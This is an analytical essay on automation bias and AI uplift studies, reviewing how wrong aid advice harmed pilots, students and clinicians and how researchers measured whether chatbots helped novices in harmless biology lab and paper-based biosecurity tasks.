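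### A poor route through the storms

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) tested how a computer's suggestions affect experienced pilots. They randomly assigned 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, to three versions of a planning tool, ten to each. Each pilot decided whether and how to reroute a flight around bad weather in four cases. In the first version, pilots sketched their own routes on a map, and the computer worked out the fuel and arrival time. In the second, they could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for a route within them. In the third, the computer suggested a route as soon as the case began.

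In one case the suggestions helped. Going north of a storm was clearly better because of the winds, but the storm looked smaller to the south. All ten pilots with automatic suggestions went north, as did nine of the ten who could request a route. Four of the ten who sketched their own routes went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three pilots in the sketching group never looked at the wind display.

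The researchers chose another case because the computer did badly on it. It treated the weather forecast as certain, so it suggested a route between two severe thunderstorms that could easily have merged. Four of the ten pilots who automatically received a suggestion chose this route, compared with three of the ten who could request a suggestion and one of the ten who sketched their own routes.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, covers the same experiment and states that one design led four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. The ratio is correct, but it compares four pilots with one. If the designs made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about three times in ten.

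The pilots' comments as they worked are more informative than the count, because they show that those who accepted the bad route had not simply obeyed the computer. Nine of the ten pilots with automatic suggestions explored more than one general direction in detail, more than in either of the other groups. But several of them worked out the safer western route, rejected it solely because of moderate turbulence near its end, and went back to the computer's plan. They did not test that plan as strictly as their own. One such pilot said afterwards that he preferred the western route to the one he had just chosen. An uplift study that measured only whether participants had considered alternatives would have missed this difference in scrutiny.

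### Better on average, far worse where the aid failed

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999, which measured both the benefit and the harm of an aid. In a simple flight simulation, 80 students kept a symbol on a moving target, watched gauges and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed points on a map. Half had an automated aid that told them when and how to respond. The report does not specify whether the researchers assigned students to the two groups at random.

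Each student faced 100 events. The aid gave the right instruction on 88, gave no alert on 6 that needed a response, and gave a wrong instruction on the other 6. The researchers told the students with the aid that it could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate. Anyone who checked them could therefore have avoided every error.

| Aid's behaviour | Events | Average correct with aid | Average correct without aid | Difference |
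|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 | +11.2 |
| No alert when one was needed | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 | −2.3 |
| Wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 | −3.9 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 | +5.0 |

(The report does not give the 6.0 in the third row, which follows by subtracting the other rows from the total. Small differences are due to rounding.)

Overall, the students with the aid scored 5 points higher than those without it. But they missed 41% of the events for which the aid gave no alert, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. They also followed 65% of the aid's wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six. The overall result combines a gain of about 11 correct responses with a loss of about 6.

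The students did not trust the aid blindly, since they believed it alerted them to about 81% of events when the real figure was 94%. Students who thought the aid improved their accuracy, or that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map, made more errors of both kinds. These correlations do not establish that the beliefs caused the errors.

This design has an advantage over many later ones because the unaided students faced the same 12 events on which the aid failed. They handled almost all of them correctly, so the events were not especially hard. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the aid must have caused most of the errors.

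### How often must the advice be right?

The same reasoning applies to any aid that is sometimes wrong. Suppose people succeed at a task 70% of the time without AI, 90% of the time when the AI's advice is right, and 40% of the time when it is wrong. Right advice then adds 20 points and wrong advice takes away 30. If p is the share of advice that is right,

net uplift = p × 20 − (1 − p) × 30 points.

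At p = 0.9 this is 18 − 3 = +15 points. At p = 0.6 it is 12 − 12 = 0, and below that the AI does more harm than good. In general, if right advice adds G points and wrong advice costs L points, an aid breaks even at

p = L ÷ (G + L),

which here is 30 ÷ 50, or 0.6. The more harm each wrong piece of advice does relative to the help from each right one, the more reliable the aid has to be.

For the students in the NASA report, G was about 13 points per event and L, averaged over missing alerts and wrong instructions, was about 52. The break-even point was therefore about 80%. The aid was right on 88% of events, so it helped overall. If it had been right on 75% and the students had responded to it in the same way, it would have made their performance worse.

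An average can also hide harm. A second AI might give correct advice only 75% of the time, but make mistakes so easy to spot that users ignore them and still succeed at their usual rate of 70%. Its net uplift is 0.75 × 20 = 15 points, the same as that of the first AI at p = 0.9, so a trial that recorded only success rates would not distinguish them. But the first AI cuts success by 30 points on a tenth of tasks, while the second AI's wrong advice leaves the success rate unchanged. If that tenth consists mostly of patients with one uncommon disease, those patients would be better off if their doctors had no AI.

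The formula treats G and L as fixed, but they probably change with p. People may check a very reliable aid less, so each of its rare errors could do more damage. Suppose that p rises from 0.9 to 0.95 and success with wrong advice falls from 40% to 20% as a result. Net uplift is then 19 − 2.5 = 16.5 points, compared with 17.5 if L stayed fixed.

### When a wrong instruction leads to a stall

Ice changes how an aircraft flies, and pilots often cannot see where the ice is. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) tested two displays with 27 commercial pilots in a moving simulator. The status display showed where the ice was, and the command display showed what to do about it. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) reports that the pilots were assigned at random to a status display,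 a command display or neither. Each group had nine pilots, and each pilot flew 20 landing approaches, 16 of them with ice. The information was right 70% of the time.

According to figures in the paper by Bragg and colleagues, stalls, in which a wing loses lift, happened in 30% of cases without an aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. Compared with having no aid, accurate information prevented 12 stalls per 100 cases and inaccurate information added 59. If the aid is right 70% of the time, the expected stall rate is 0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 89, or about 39%, which is worse than having no aid. The aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to break even.

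These figures are rough. The exact stall rate with inaccurate information is 88.89%, which matches 8 stalls in 9, so it may come from very few flights. Still, chance alone is unlikely to explain a rise from 30% to almost 90%, and Sarter and Schroeder also report that performance was worse with inaccurate information than with no aid.

Wrong information did more damage when the display gave it as a command, and when the icing condition was unfamiliar. A pilot who is told where the ice is must still work out what to do, and may notice that the information doesn't fit the way the aircraft is behaving. A command removes that step, which saves time when the command is right. Bragg and colleagues suggest that commands may still be preferable in an emergency that leaves no time to think. A chatbot can also give either information or commands, so an uplift study should report which of these its participants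 mostly received.

### Planted errors in medicine

Medical researchers have also inserted wrong answers into what doctors believe is an AI's output. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) asked 27 radiologists to categorize mammograms after showing them a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at all three levels of experience chose the correct category in 80% to 82% of cases. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were correct in 20% of cases, moderately experienced ones in 25% and very experienced ones in 46%.

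The fall is large, but comparing right suggestions with wrong ones does not show how much of it was harm. That depends on how often the radiologists would have been correct without any suggestion. If they would have been right 75% of the time, wrong suggestions lowered the least experienced group's accuracy by 55 points and right ones raised it by about 5.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023) was a randomised study that included an unaided baseline. In it, 457 clinicians read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. A standard AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. The researchers also tested deliberately biased models, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia whenever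 a patient was 80 or older. These lowered accuracy by 11.3 points from the unaided baseline (95% interval 7.2 to 15.5).

The harm was about four times the benefit. If a hospital's software behaved like the biased model on a fifth of patients and like the standard model on the rest, the gains and losses would roughly cancel out. The clinicians saw only written cases and could not examine a patient or order another test to check the AI's answer, so its mistakes might be easier to catch with real patients.

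*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Each worked through six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. One group received recommendations without deliberate errors, while the other received recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases. Diagnostic accuracy averaged about 85% in the first group and 73% in the second, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

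If the planted errors had no effect on the other three cases, they lowered scores by about 28 points on each affected case. The physicians did not have to open the recommendations and could check them against their normal reference sources. But both groups had access to AI, so the trial measured the effect of the errors, not uplift. Even the group with flawed advice might have done better than physicians without any AI.

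The people in these studies were experts or nearly so and knew enough to judge the advice, but a novice using a chatbot for an unfamiliar task may not. If she follows a wrong answer that she had no way of checking, this isn't strictly automation bias, but the effect on her success is the same and is included in the measured uplift.

### What has protected people?

Expertise helps people resist wrong advice in some settings but has never fully protected them. In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, the most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as the least experienced, though the three groups were small, with 27 people in total. Layton and colleagues found no apparent relationship between pilots' flying experience and their performance. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that automation bias affects both experts and beginners.

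Explanations have helped less than their advocates hoped. Jabbour and colleagues showed some clinicians images marking the areas of the chest X-ray that had influenced the AI. When the model was biased, the images often highlighted irrelevant areas, which should have warned clinicians. Yet accuracy was only 2.3 points higher with the explanations than without them, and the interval (−2.7 to 7.2) is consistent with either no effect or a moderately useful one. An explanation helps only if the reader examines it and recognises bad reasoning.

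Simple warnings have not worked well. All the students who used the aid in the NASA experiment had been told that it could fail. In a second experiment, Skitka tested stronger measures on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Some were told that they could check the aid's instructions, some were told that they must, and some received training on omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

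Only the training about the two kinds of error clearly reduced how often students followed wrong instructions. Students who received it followed an average of 2.6 of 6, compared with 3.8 with the ordinary training and 3.3 among those told they must check. Neither the "Verify" label nor a second crew member had a detectable effect, although the second person also had multiplication problems to do and may have been distracted. No measure reduced omission errors. That may be because a wrong instruction gives people something to check, whereas they must keep watching everything to catch a missing alert.

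Parasuraman and Manzey state that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This is true if "prevent" means eliminate, but Skitka's training cut commission errors by about a third, which would be useful in a cockpit or a clinic. The students took the test straight after the training, so the result doesn't show whether the benefit lasts. The physicians studied by Qazi and colleagues had spent far longer learning about AI and were still misled. But that trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced how much they were misled.

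Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, tested whether accountability reduces errors among 25 airline pilots in simulated flights with planted automation failures. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect on their errors. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what the researchers had told them, checked the automation more and made fewer errors. This second finding is a correlation, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

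Telling people how reliable the aid is at each moment looks more promising. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, returned to the icing problem with 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability. The others also saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence in its own judgment. Pilots who saw the display had significantly fewer stalls, estimated the aid's accuracy better and were more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work.

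A pilot who knows only that an aid is "70% reliable" cannot tell which 30% of its advice to doubt. Displaying the aid's confidence can help pilots identify that advice, provided the aid is wrong more often when its confidence is low. A display that showed high confidence in wrong answers could make pilots' performance worse. That experiment compared two versions of the aid, so it does not establish that pilots with the better version did better than they would have alone.

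In *Bias in the Loop* (2026), 2,784 people checked whether an AI had correctly extracted numbers from tables in companies' greenhouse gas reports. Some only had to flag a wrong number, while others also had to supply the right one. The extra work made people more likely to accept wrong numbers. People who were sceptical of AI found more of the errors than people who favoured automation, but this too is a correlation.

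The better-supported measures either help people decide which advice to doubt or make it easier for them to act on their doubts. General reminders to be careful do neither. Most of the evidence comes from single experiments with a few dozen people, and few researchers have compared several measures on the same task.

### Recording whether the advice was right

Researchers can measure how much harm wrong advice does in an uplift study only if they record whether each important piece of advice was right. With a chatbot, this means saving the transcripts and having graders judge the advice without knowing whether the participant succeeded. Advice may be partly right, or right but incomplete, so the graders need fixed categories, and at least two of them should rate the same sample. They should also record whether the participant followed the advice, because a wrong answer that nobody used calls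 for a different remedy from one that ruined the task.

The control arm needs to do the same tasks, because AI tends to be wrong on cases that people also find hard. In the earlier example with p = 0.8, unaided people succeed 70% of the time overall. Suppose they succeed on 75% of the tasks where the AI's advice is right and 50% of those where it is wrong. People with the AI still score 90% and 40%, so net uplift is still 10 points. But wrong advice now lowers success on the affected tasks by 10 points instead of 30. Comparing the 40% with the overall average of 70% would count the difficulty of those tasks as harm from the AI.

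Sorting conversations by the quality of the advice has the same weakness as a per-protocol analysis, because it no longer compares the randomised groups. Participants who describe their situation clearly get better answers, and they might have outperformed the others even without the AI.

Planting errors in the AI's advice lets researchers decide at random who sees a wrong answer. It also gives them enough wrong answers to study. Without planted errors, a trial with 100 people in the treatment arm, one task each and advice that is right 90% of the time would give only about 10 people wrong advice. If 4 of them succeeded, the 95% confidence interval around that 40% success rate would extend roughly 30 percentage points either way.

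Planted errors may be more obvious or more persuasive than the mistakes a model makes on its own. A high rate of planted errors can also distort the results, because people who meet many errors may become suspicious and check more than they would with a model that is seldom wrong. The aid failed on 12% of events in the NASA experiment and 30% of the time in the first icing study, and ChatGPT's recommendations contained planted errors in half of the cases that one group of physicians saw in Pakistan. Researchers can reduce both problems by planting mistakes that the model has actually made, at close to its real error rate, but they then need many more participants to observe the same number of errors.

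## Does AI help novices do laboratory biology?

In most of those experiments, people only had to make a judgment or press the right button. Laboratory biology also takes manual skill. A beginner has to measure tiny volumes of liquid, keep cells alive and uncontaminated for weeks, and notice when something looks wrong. Because of concern that chatbots could help novices make biological weapons, researchers study whether chatbots help them with harmless laboratory tasks that require some of the same skills.

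In a wet-lab study, participants do physical laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier wet-lab studies, including work by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, as rare and either short, limited to ten participants or fewer, or both. The paper's own trial had 153 participants and lasted eight weeks.

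### Eight weeks without a teacher

Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in synthetic biology, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to the AI arm and 76 to an internet-only control arm. Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions.

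There were five tasks. The warm-up was to pipette liquids accurately. The three core tasks were cell culture (keeping human cells alive over several generations), molecular cloning (joining pieces of DNA) and virus production (making a harmless virus that biologists use to carry genes into cells). These three represent the main skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The last task was to measure the amount of RNA in a sample.

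The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions. Participants had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment, and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked.

Everyone took a four-hour course on using chatbots before random assignment. The control arm could use search engines, YouTube, online textbooks and forums, but could not post questions or message anyone. Firewalls blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search results. The AI arm had the same resources plus the leading models of the time from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the safety classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests. The researchers added two newer models that came out during the trial.

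In exit surveys, 4 of the 76 control participants admitted to occasionally using AI. Excluding them changed none of the conclusions. Others may have used AI without admitting it, but the firewalls make heavy use during the sessions unlikely.

The scientists who assessed the work did not know which arm it came from. Participants submitted samples under code names, and two couriers who took no part in the assessment shuffled the samples from both arms. The criteria were mostly instrument readings, such as the share of cells still alive, so scoring them required little judgment. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, paid for part of the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

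### The results the researchers had planned

The pre-registered primary outcome was success at all three core tasks. Success at each task after the warm-up was a secondary outcome. The table gives the intention-to-treat results.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 81.8% | 77.6% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
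| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| Molecular cloning | 15.6% | 18.4% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| RNA measurement | 10.4% | 6.6% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four with AI and five without. That was far fewer than the researchers had planned for, and fewer than forecasters expected in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues. The trial found no evidence that AI helped people complete the whole sequence, but with so few completions it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

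The AI arm did better on two of the three core tasks but slightly worse on the primary outcome, which counts only people who completed all three. Fourteen people produced the virus with AI and nine without, while 12 succeeded at cloning with AI and 14 without. With numbers this small, the primary outcome depends on how many of the same people happened to succeed at every task. If two more people in the AI arm had completed all three, that arm would have come out ahead.

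Cell culture had the largest difference in success rates, with a P value of 0.059. The researchers used a one-sided test, which can detect only an increase in success with AI. The more usual two-sided test would roughly double the P value. Cell culture was also one of four secondary outcomes, and the researchers did not adjust for testing several outcomes. Hong and colleagues write in their discussion that AI improved performance in cell culture, but the planned comparison of success rates is only suggestive evidence of this.

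The researchers replaced the planned statistical test with one better suited to small numbers, and after the sessions ended they lowered the amount of virus that counted as success. They made both changes before they learned who was in which arm, so they could not have chosen them to favour either arm.

### Leaving out people who missed sessions

The researchers also ran a planned per-protocol analysis of the 128 people, 64 in each arm, who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Of these, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of those without it (P = 0.025). No other comparison of success rates in the trial was statistically significant.

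This result is weaker evidence than its P value suggests, because attendance came after random assignment and AI may have affected it. Weak participants without AI might have become discouraged and left, while equally weak participants with AI kept coming because the chatbot always suggested something else to try. The analysis would then compare the stronger part of the control arm with nearly all of the AI arm, and would understate the benefit. If AI instead frustrated weak participants into leaving, the analysis would overstate the benefit. Similar numbers left each group (13 with AI and 12 without), but the kinds of people who left may have differed between the groups.

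The per-protocol analysis also provides no new evidence of a benefit. In the full analysis, 53 people succeeded with AI and 42 without it, a difference of 11. The per-protocol analysis excluded 25 people, 21 of whom had failed, which left 51 successes with AI and 40 without it. The difference is still 11 people, but it is a larger percentage because the groups are smaller.

### Pooling the tasks afterwards

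Because so few people completed the core tasks, the researchers added an analysis they had not planned, using a Bayesian model to combine results from all five tasks. The model treats AI's effects on different tasks as related, so it pulls each task's estimate towards the average, especially when data are scarce. It also allows for differences in skill between participants.

The statistical model gave an estimated risk ratio of 1.32 (95% credible interval 0.69 to 2.35) for completing all three core tasks. The raw figures give a ratio of 0.79. The model's estimate is higher because it also uses the other results, most of which favoured AI. For a typical new task of the same kind, the model predicted a risk ratio of 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helps.

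If 10% of novices could do such a task with the internet alone, the analysis predicts that about 14% could do it with AI, with a plausible range of 7% to 26%. A very large average benefit from mid-2025 models is therefore unlikely, but a doubling is still plausible, so Hong and colleagues' conclusion that the models "did not substantially increase" completion is a little too firm.

The researchers chose among four versions of the model by testing how well each predicted data not used to fit it. All four gave similar pooled estimates, so the choice matters little. A more serious limitation is that the prediction for a "typical" task generalises from only five tasks, which the researchers picked for their relevance to building viruses, not at random from laboratory work.

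### Getting further without finishing

A success rate counts someone who fails at the last step of a task the same as someone who never starts, even though the first person has learned more. The researchers had therefore pre-registered a milestone for each task that marked partial success. A larger share of the AI arm reached the milestone in three of the four tasks after the warm-up, namely cell culture (75.3% against 64.5%), cloning (28.6% against 23.7%) and RNA measurement (18.2% against 9.2%). The arms were level on the fourth, virus production. None of the differences was statistically significant.

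In an exploratory analysis, the researchers divided the same four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI arm had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. (In its own summary, Active Site counts 17 steps, with the AI arm ahead on 16.) The researchers also estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people reach a later step.

The AI arm's lead on 21 of 22 steps overstates its advantage, because the steps of a task are sequential. Anyone who reaches the fifth step has already passed the first four, so a group that starts ahead tends to stay ahead. Some early steps are also easy, such as reporting that one has begun or requesting materials that need not be the right ones. The AI arm made its first requests for cloning materials sooner, but took about as long as the other arm to request the correct ones. AI probably helped people get started, but the evidence that it helped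 them later on is weaker.

AI may also have saved time. On average, participants with AI spent about six fewer days without a success in cell culture than those without it (P = 0.02). This average counts people who never succeeded as having used the whole period, so it partly reflects the higher success rate with AI. Time is also hard to interpret because participants chose which tasks to work on each day, so someone who put off cell culture to attempt cloning would appear slow at cell culture.

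### How much depends on practical skill?

Mid-2025 models beat most experts on written biology tests, so many people expected them to help novices more than they did. A common explanation is that lab work depends on tacit knowledge, which people find hard to write down and learn mostly by doing. A text-based chatbot can describe how to handle cells but cannot give someone the manual skill to do it.

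Participants' opinions partly fit this explanation. In both arms, they named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot. Videos show how to move and what healthy cells look like. But participants with AI divided their time between chatbots from three companies, so comparing YouTube with each chatbot separately understates how useful the chatbots were together.

Writing for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that people overrate tacit knowledge as an obstacle. They point out that the term covers physical skills learned through practice, expert judgment that could be written down but usually isn't, and knowledge spread across a team. By their estimate, a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but learning to diagnose a failure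 that no manual describes takes years. They accept that expert judgment is a real barrier, but think biosecurity professionals rely too much on a lack of basic skills to keep people safe.

The trial partly supports Jia and colleagues. More than half of the control arm kept cells alive through three generations without a teacher or a chatbot, although the researchers had expected tacit knowledge to make this task hard. But only 12% of that arm produced the virus. Jia and colleagues also cite the roughly 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the US in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter a yearly synthetic biology competition. These numbers show that many people can learn laboratory skills, but they are weak evidence of how fast a person learns alone, because most of these students had teachers, classmates and equipment that somebody else had set up.

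### Did participants use the models badly?

The models may have been able to give better help than participants got out of them. This elicitation problem also affected members of the public who asked chatbots about their symptoms. METR's post adds that developers may need months to build tools that make a new model more useful. The trial may therefore have underestimated how much the same models could help novices with more practice or better software.

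Some participants barely used the models, while the heaviest user generated 1.4 million tokens (words or parts of words) over the eight weeks. Participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day. Neither the amount of use nor the number of images uploaded predicted success at cell culture, but scores on a test of non-verbal reasoning did, in the two arms combined.

Hong and colleagues take this as evidence that more use does not simply bring more success. The data cannot show whether it does, because participants chose how much to use the models. People whose cells keep dying have more reason to ask for help, which would hide a real benefit. The estimates are also imprecise. Heavier use could plausibly have been associated with odds of success anywhere from 29% lower to almost three times as high.

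Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration. The AI group's growing doubt could mean that the models were less useful than participants first thought, or that participants never learned to get good answers from them.

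### When the models were wrong

The transcripts contain more direct evidence for a third explanation, that the models gave better help with some tasks than with others. Participants got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but cloning required the models to analyse DNA sequences and recommend particular materials, and they often got these wrong. The results follow the same pattern, with the AI arm ahead by 14 points in cell culture and behind by 3 in cloning.

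In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) used chat transcripts and participants' laboratory notebooks to examine the cloning task more closely for SecureBio and RAND. Before starting bench work, participants had to choose suitable pieces of DNA from a collection and a method for joining them. They could do this entirely on a computer, so a language model should have been especially useful.

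The original coding counted a request for materials as correct if it included the right pieces of DNA, even if it also included wrong ones, as many requests did. By that measure, 56 of the 60 people in the AI arm who requested materials requested the correct ones, but only 12 went on to succeed. The gap between 56 and 12 is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that most people had a good plan but lacked the practical skill to carry it out.

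Rodriguez and colleagues instead recorded what each person used in their last attempt. Of the 60 people, 27 used the wrong pieces, and another 4 used the right pieces with the wrong method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked. Counting only them raises the success rate at the bench from 21% (12 of 56) to as much as 41% (12 of 29). Bad plans, many of which followed bad advice, caused a large share of the failures that a reader of the original data would have blamed on poor lab technique.

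The 41% probably overestimates how often novices in general would succeed with a correct plan, because those who chose the right pieces may have been more able or more careful than the rest. Counting only the last attempt could also exaggerate the role of planning, because someone who began with a correct plan, made a mistake carrying it out in the lab and then switched to a wrong plan would count as having failed at planning. Practical skill still mattered, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan did not succeed.

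These counts also cover only the AI arm, so they cannot show how much the bad advice reduced uplift. People in the control arm had to make the same choices with a search engine and may have chosen wrongly just as often. Their success rate in cloning was about the same as the AI arm's.

### What newer models might change

Rodriguez and colleagues also compared the mid-2025 models with models from 2026. The newer models no longer made several of the mistakes that had mattered most, and they handled badly written prompts much better. The second improvement may matter as much as the first, because novices often don't know which details to include in a question. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that a future trial could find greater uplift.

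If all 60 people who requested materials had received and followed a correct plan, and 41% of them had then succeeded at the bench, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI arm (32%) would have completed the cloning task, compared with 18% in the control arm. The AI arm would have been 14 points ahead instead of slightly behind. This rough estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the people who had been misled were as good at the bench as the others.

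Only a new trial can test those assumptions. A better answer early in a conversation would have changed what the participant asked next, so the rest of the old transcript doesn't show what would have happened. Participants might also have ignored correct advice, as clinical officers in Kenya often did. Better models could help in ways the old transcripts don't show, such as by spotting contaminated cells in a photograph that nobody thought to upload in 2025.

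In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) makes a similar point about benchmarks. A model that can find errors planted in a published laboratory protocol may still be unable to help someone work out why an experiment failed.

### One final result or a record of every step?

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to make a harmless protein, a task that takes about three days. All ten could use the internet, and five also had ChatGPT o1.

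On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT completed all three days, compared with one of the five without it. If ChatGPT made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about half the time. After a second attempt, the totals were four with ChatGPT and three without, and tests confirmed the protein in samples from three people with ChatGPT and two without. Staff gave brief help to anyone who got stuck, which probably made the groups' results more alike. The results are compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or some harm.

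The observations are more useful than the counts because they reveal problems that a developer could act on and that a success rate would not show. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with voice and video, which kept giving instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. They found the voice and video distracting and mostly went back to reading text. Later participants, who used o1, complained that its long answers slowed the work down.

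Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies should stop looking for a statistically significant yes or no, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and laboratory studies will usually be too small. They would instead divide the work into segments and record the number and kinds of mistakes in each, along with how people used the AI. Everyone would attempt every segment, even after failing the one before. In Active Site's trial, by contrast, only people who had succeeded at cell culture could try to produce the virus, so the trial could not show whether AI would have helped the others with that task.

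There is a strong case for recording more about each participant, but not for dropping hypothesis tests. Researchers randomise and recruit large groups because people differ. A detailed record of ten people can suggest how AI helps or misleads them, but it cannot show that people with AI make fewer mistakes than people without it. Testing each part of a task separately also has a drawback, because someone who can do each part from a fresh start may still be unable to do the whole task.

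A large trial can use detailed records and still test a hypothesis, provided the researchers choose the primary outcome beforehand. Otherwise, with 22 steps to choose from, they could pick whichever made AI look most or least helpful. Hong and colleagues' analysis of how far each person got used far more of the data than a count of the nine complete successes, and it would have been much stronger evidence if they had made it their primary outcome. The records also have to be accurate. In the cloning task, the original data listed 56 people in the AI arm as having chosen the correct DNA, but their notebooks showed that only 33 had used it in their last attempt.

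## Does AI improve answers and plans in biosecurity studies done on paper?

Laboratory trials are slow and expensive, and researchers cannot ethically let anyone carry out a dangerous plan, so most biosecurity uplift studies assess only what participants write. In some, participants answer difficult questions written by experts, and researchers mark the answers against a key. In others, participants write a plan or laboratory protocol, and experts grade it.

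Marking answers against a key takes little judgment. Planning tasks are closer to real work because participants must decide for themselves what matters, but the grades are experts' opinions of plans that nobody has tried.

### Small gains with early models

In a RAND study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had small teams write plans using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Experts graded the plans for viability and found no significant difference between the two groups. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) report that the comparison had a P value of 0.64 and included 15 teams in total. The RAND teams used models from the summer of 2023.

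Fifteen teams provide only 15 results, however many people are on each team. Even if the teams were split equally between conditions, a study of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were at least about one and a half standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much scores typically vary from the average. The study is therefore weak evidence that the models made no difference.

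*Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (OpenAI, 2024) tested GPT-4 with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of each group had only the internet, and half also had the model. On a 10-point scale, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher with the model among experts and 0.25 points higher among students. OpenAI reported that none of the gains was statistically significant.

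That verdict depended on a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual cut-off of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that the correction was too strict, since some of the gains in accuracy would have been significant without it. Some correction is reasonable when a study measures many outcomes, but Bonferroni overcorrects when the outcomes overlap, as accuracy and completeness do. It also makes a small study less sensitive. With 25 people per arm, the smallest difference a study can reliably detect is about 0.8 standard deviations without the correction, and about 1.0 if it corrects for ten comparisons.

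The size of the gain matters more than the argument about its statistical significance. It was under one point on a ten-point scale, and the estimate was uncertain. GPT-4 may have helped the experts a little, but the study could neither establish that nor rule it out.

### Novices with better models

A later study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect. It tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology tasks and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. The treatment group could use several leading models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

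Novices' adjusted accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and just over 17% with models, roughly three and a half times as high. The paper describes novices with models as 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), which overstates the gain because 4.16 is an odds ratio. Starting from 5%, the interval corresponds to an accuracy with models of 12% to 27%.

On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices scored 5% without models and 28% with them. The gain is large, but the ratio between the scores is impressive partly because novices scored so low without models. Participants earned credit for a question only if they selected every true statement and no false ones. A blind guess on a question with five statements would succeed one time in 32, or 3%, so novices without models did little better than guessing.

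Models did not help on one long virology task, where people who used them scored 53% and people who didn't scored 58%. Both groups had received a published paper that contained much of what they needed. The researchers suggest that this removed the models' main advantage, which was finding the right source.

### Ten people, hundreds of answers

Ten of the study's participants, mostly with backgrounds in the arts or social sciences, answered all the written questions over two months. The other 47 could program and did the coding and long-form tasks, usually one task each.

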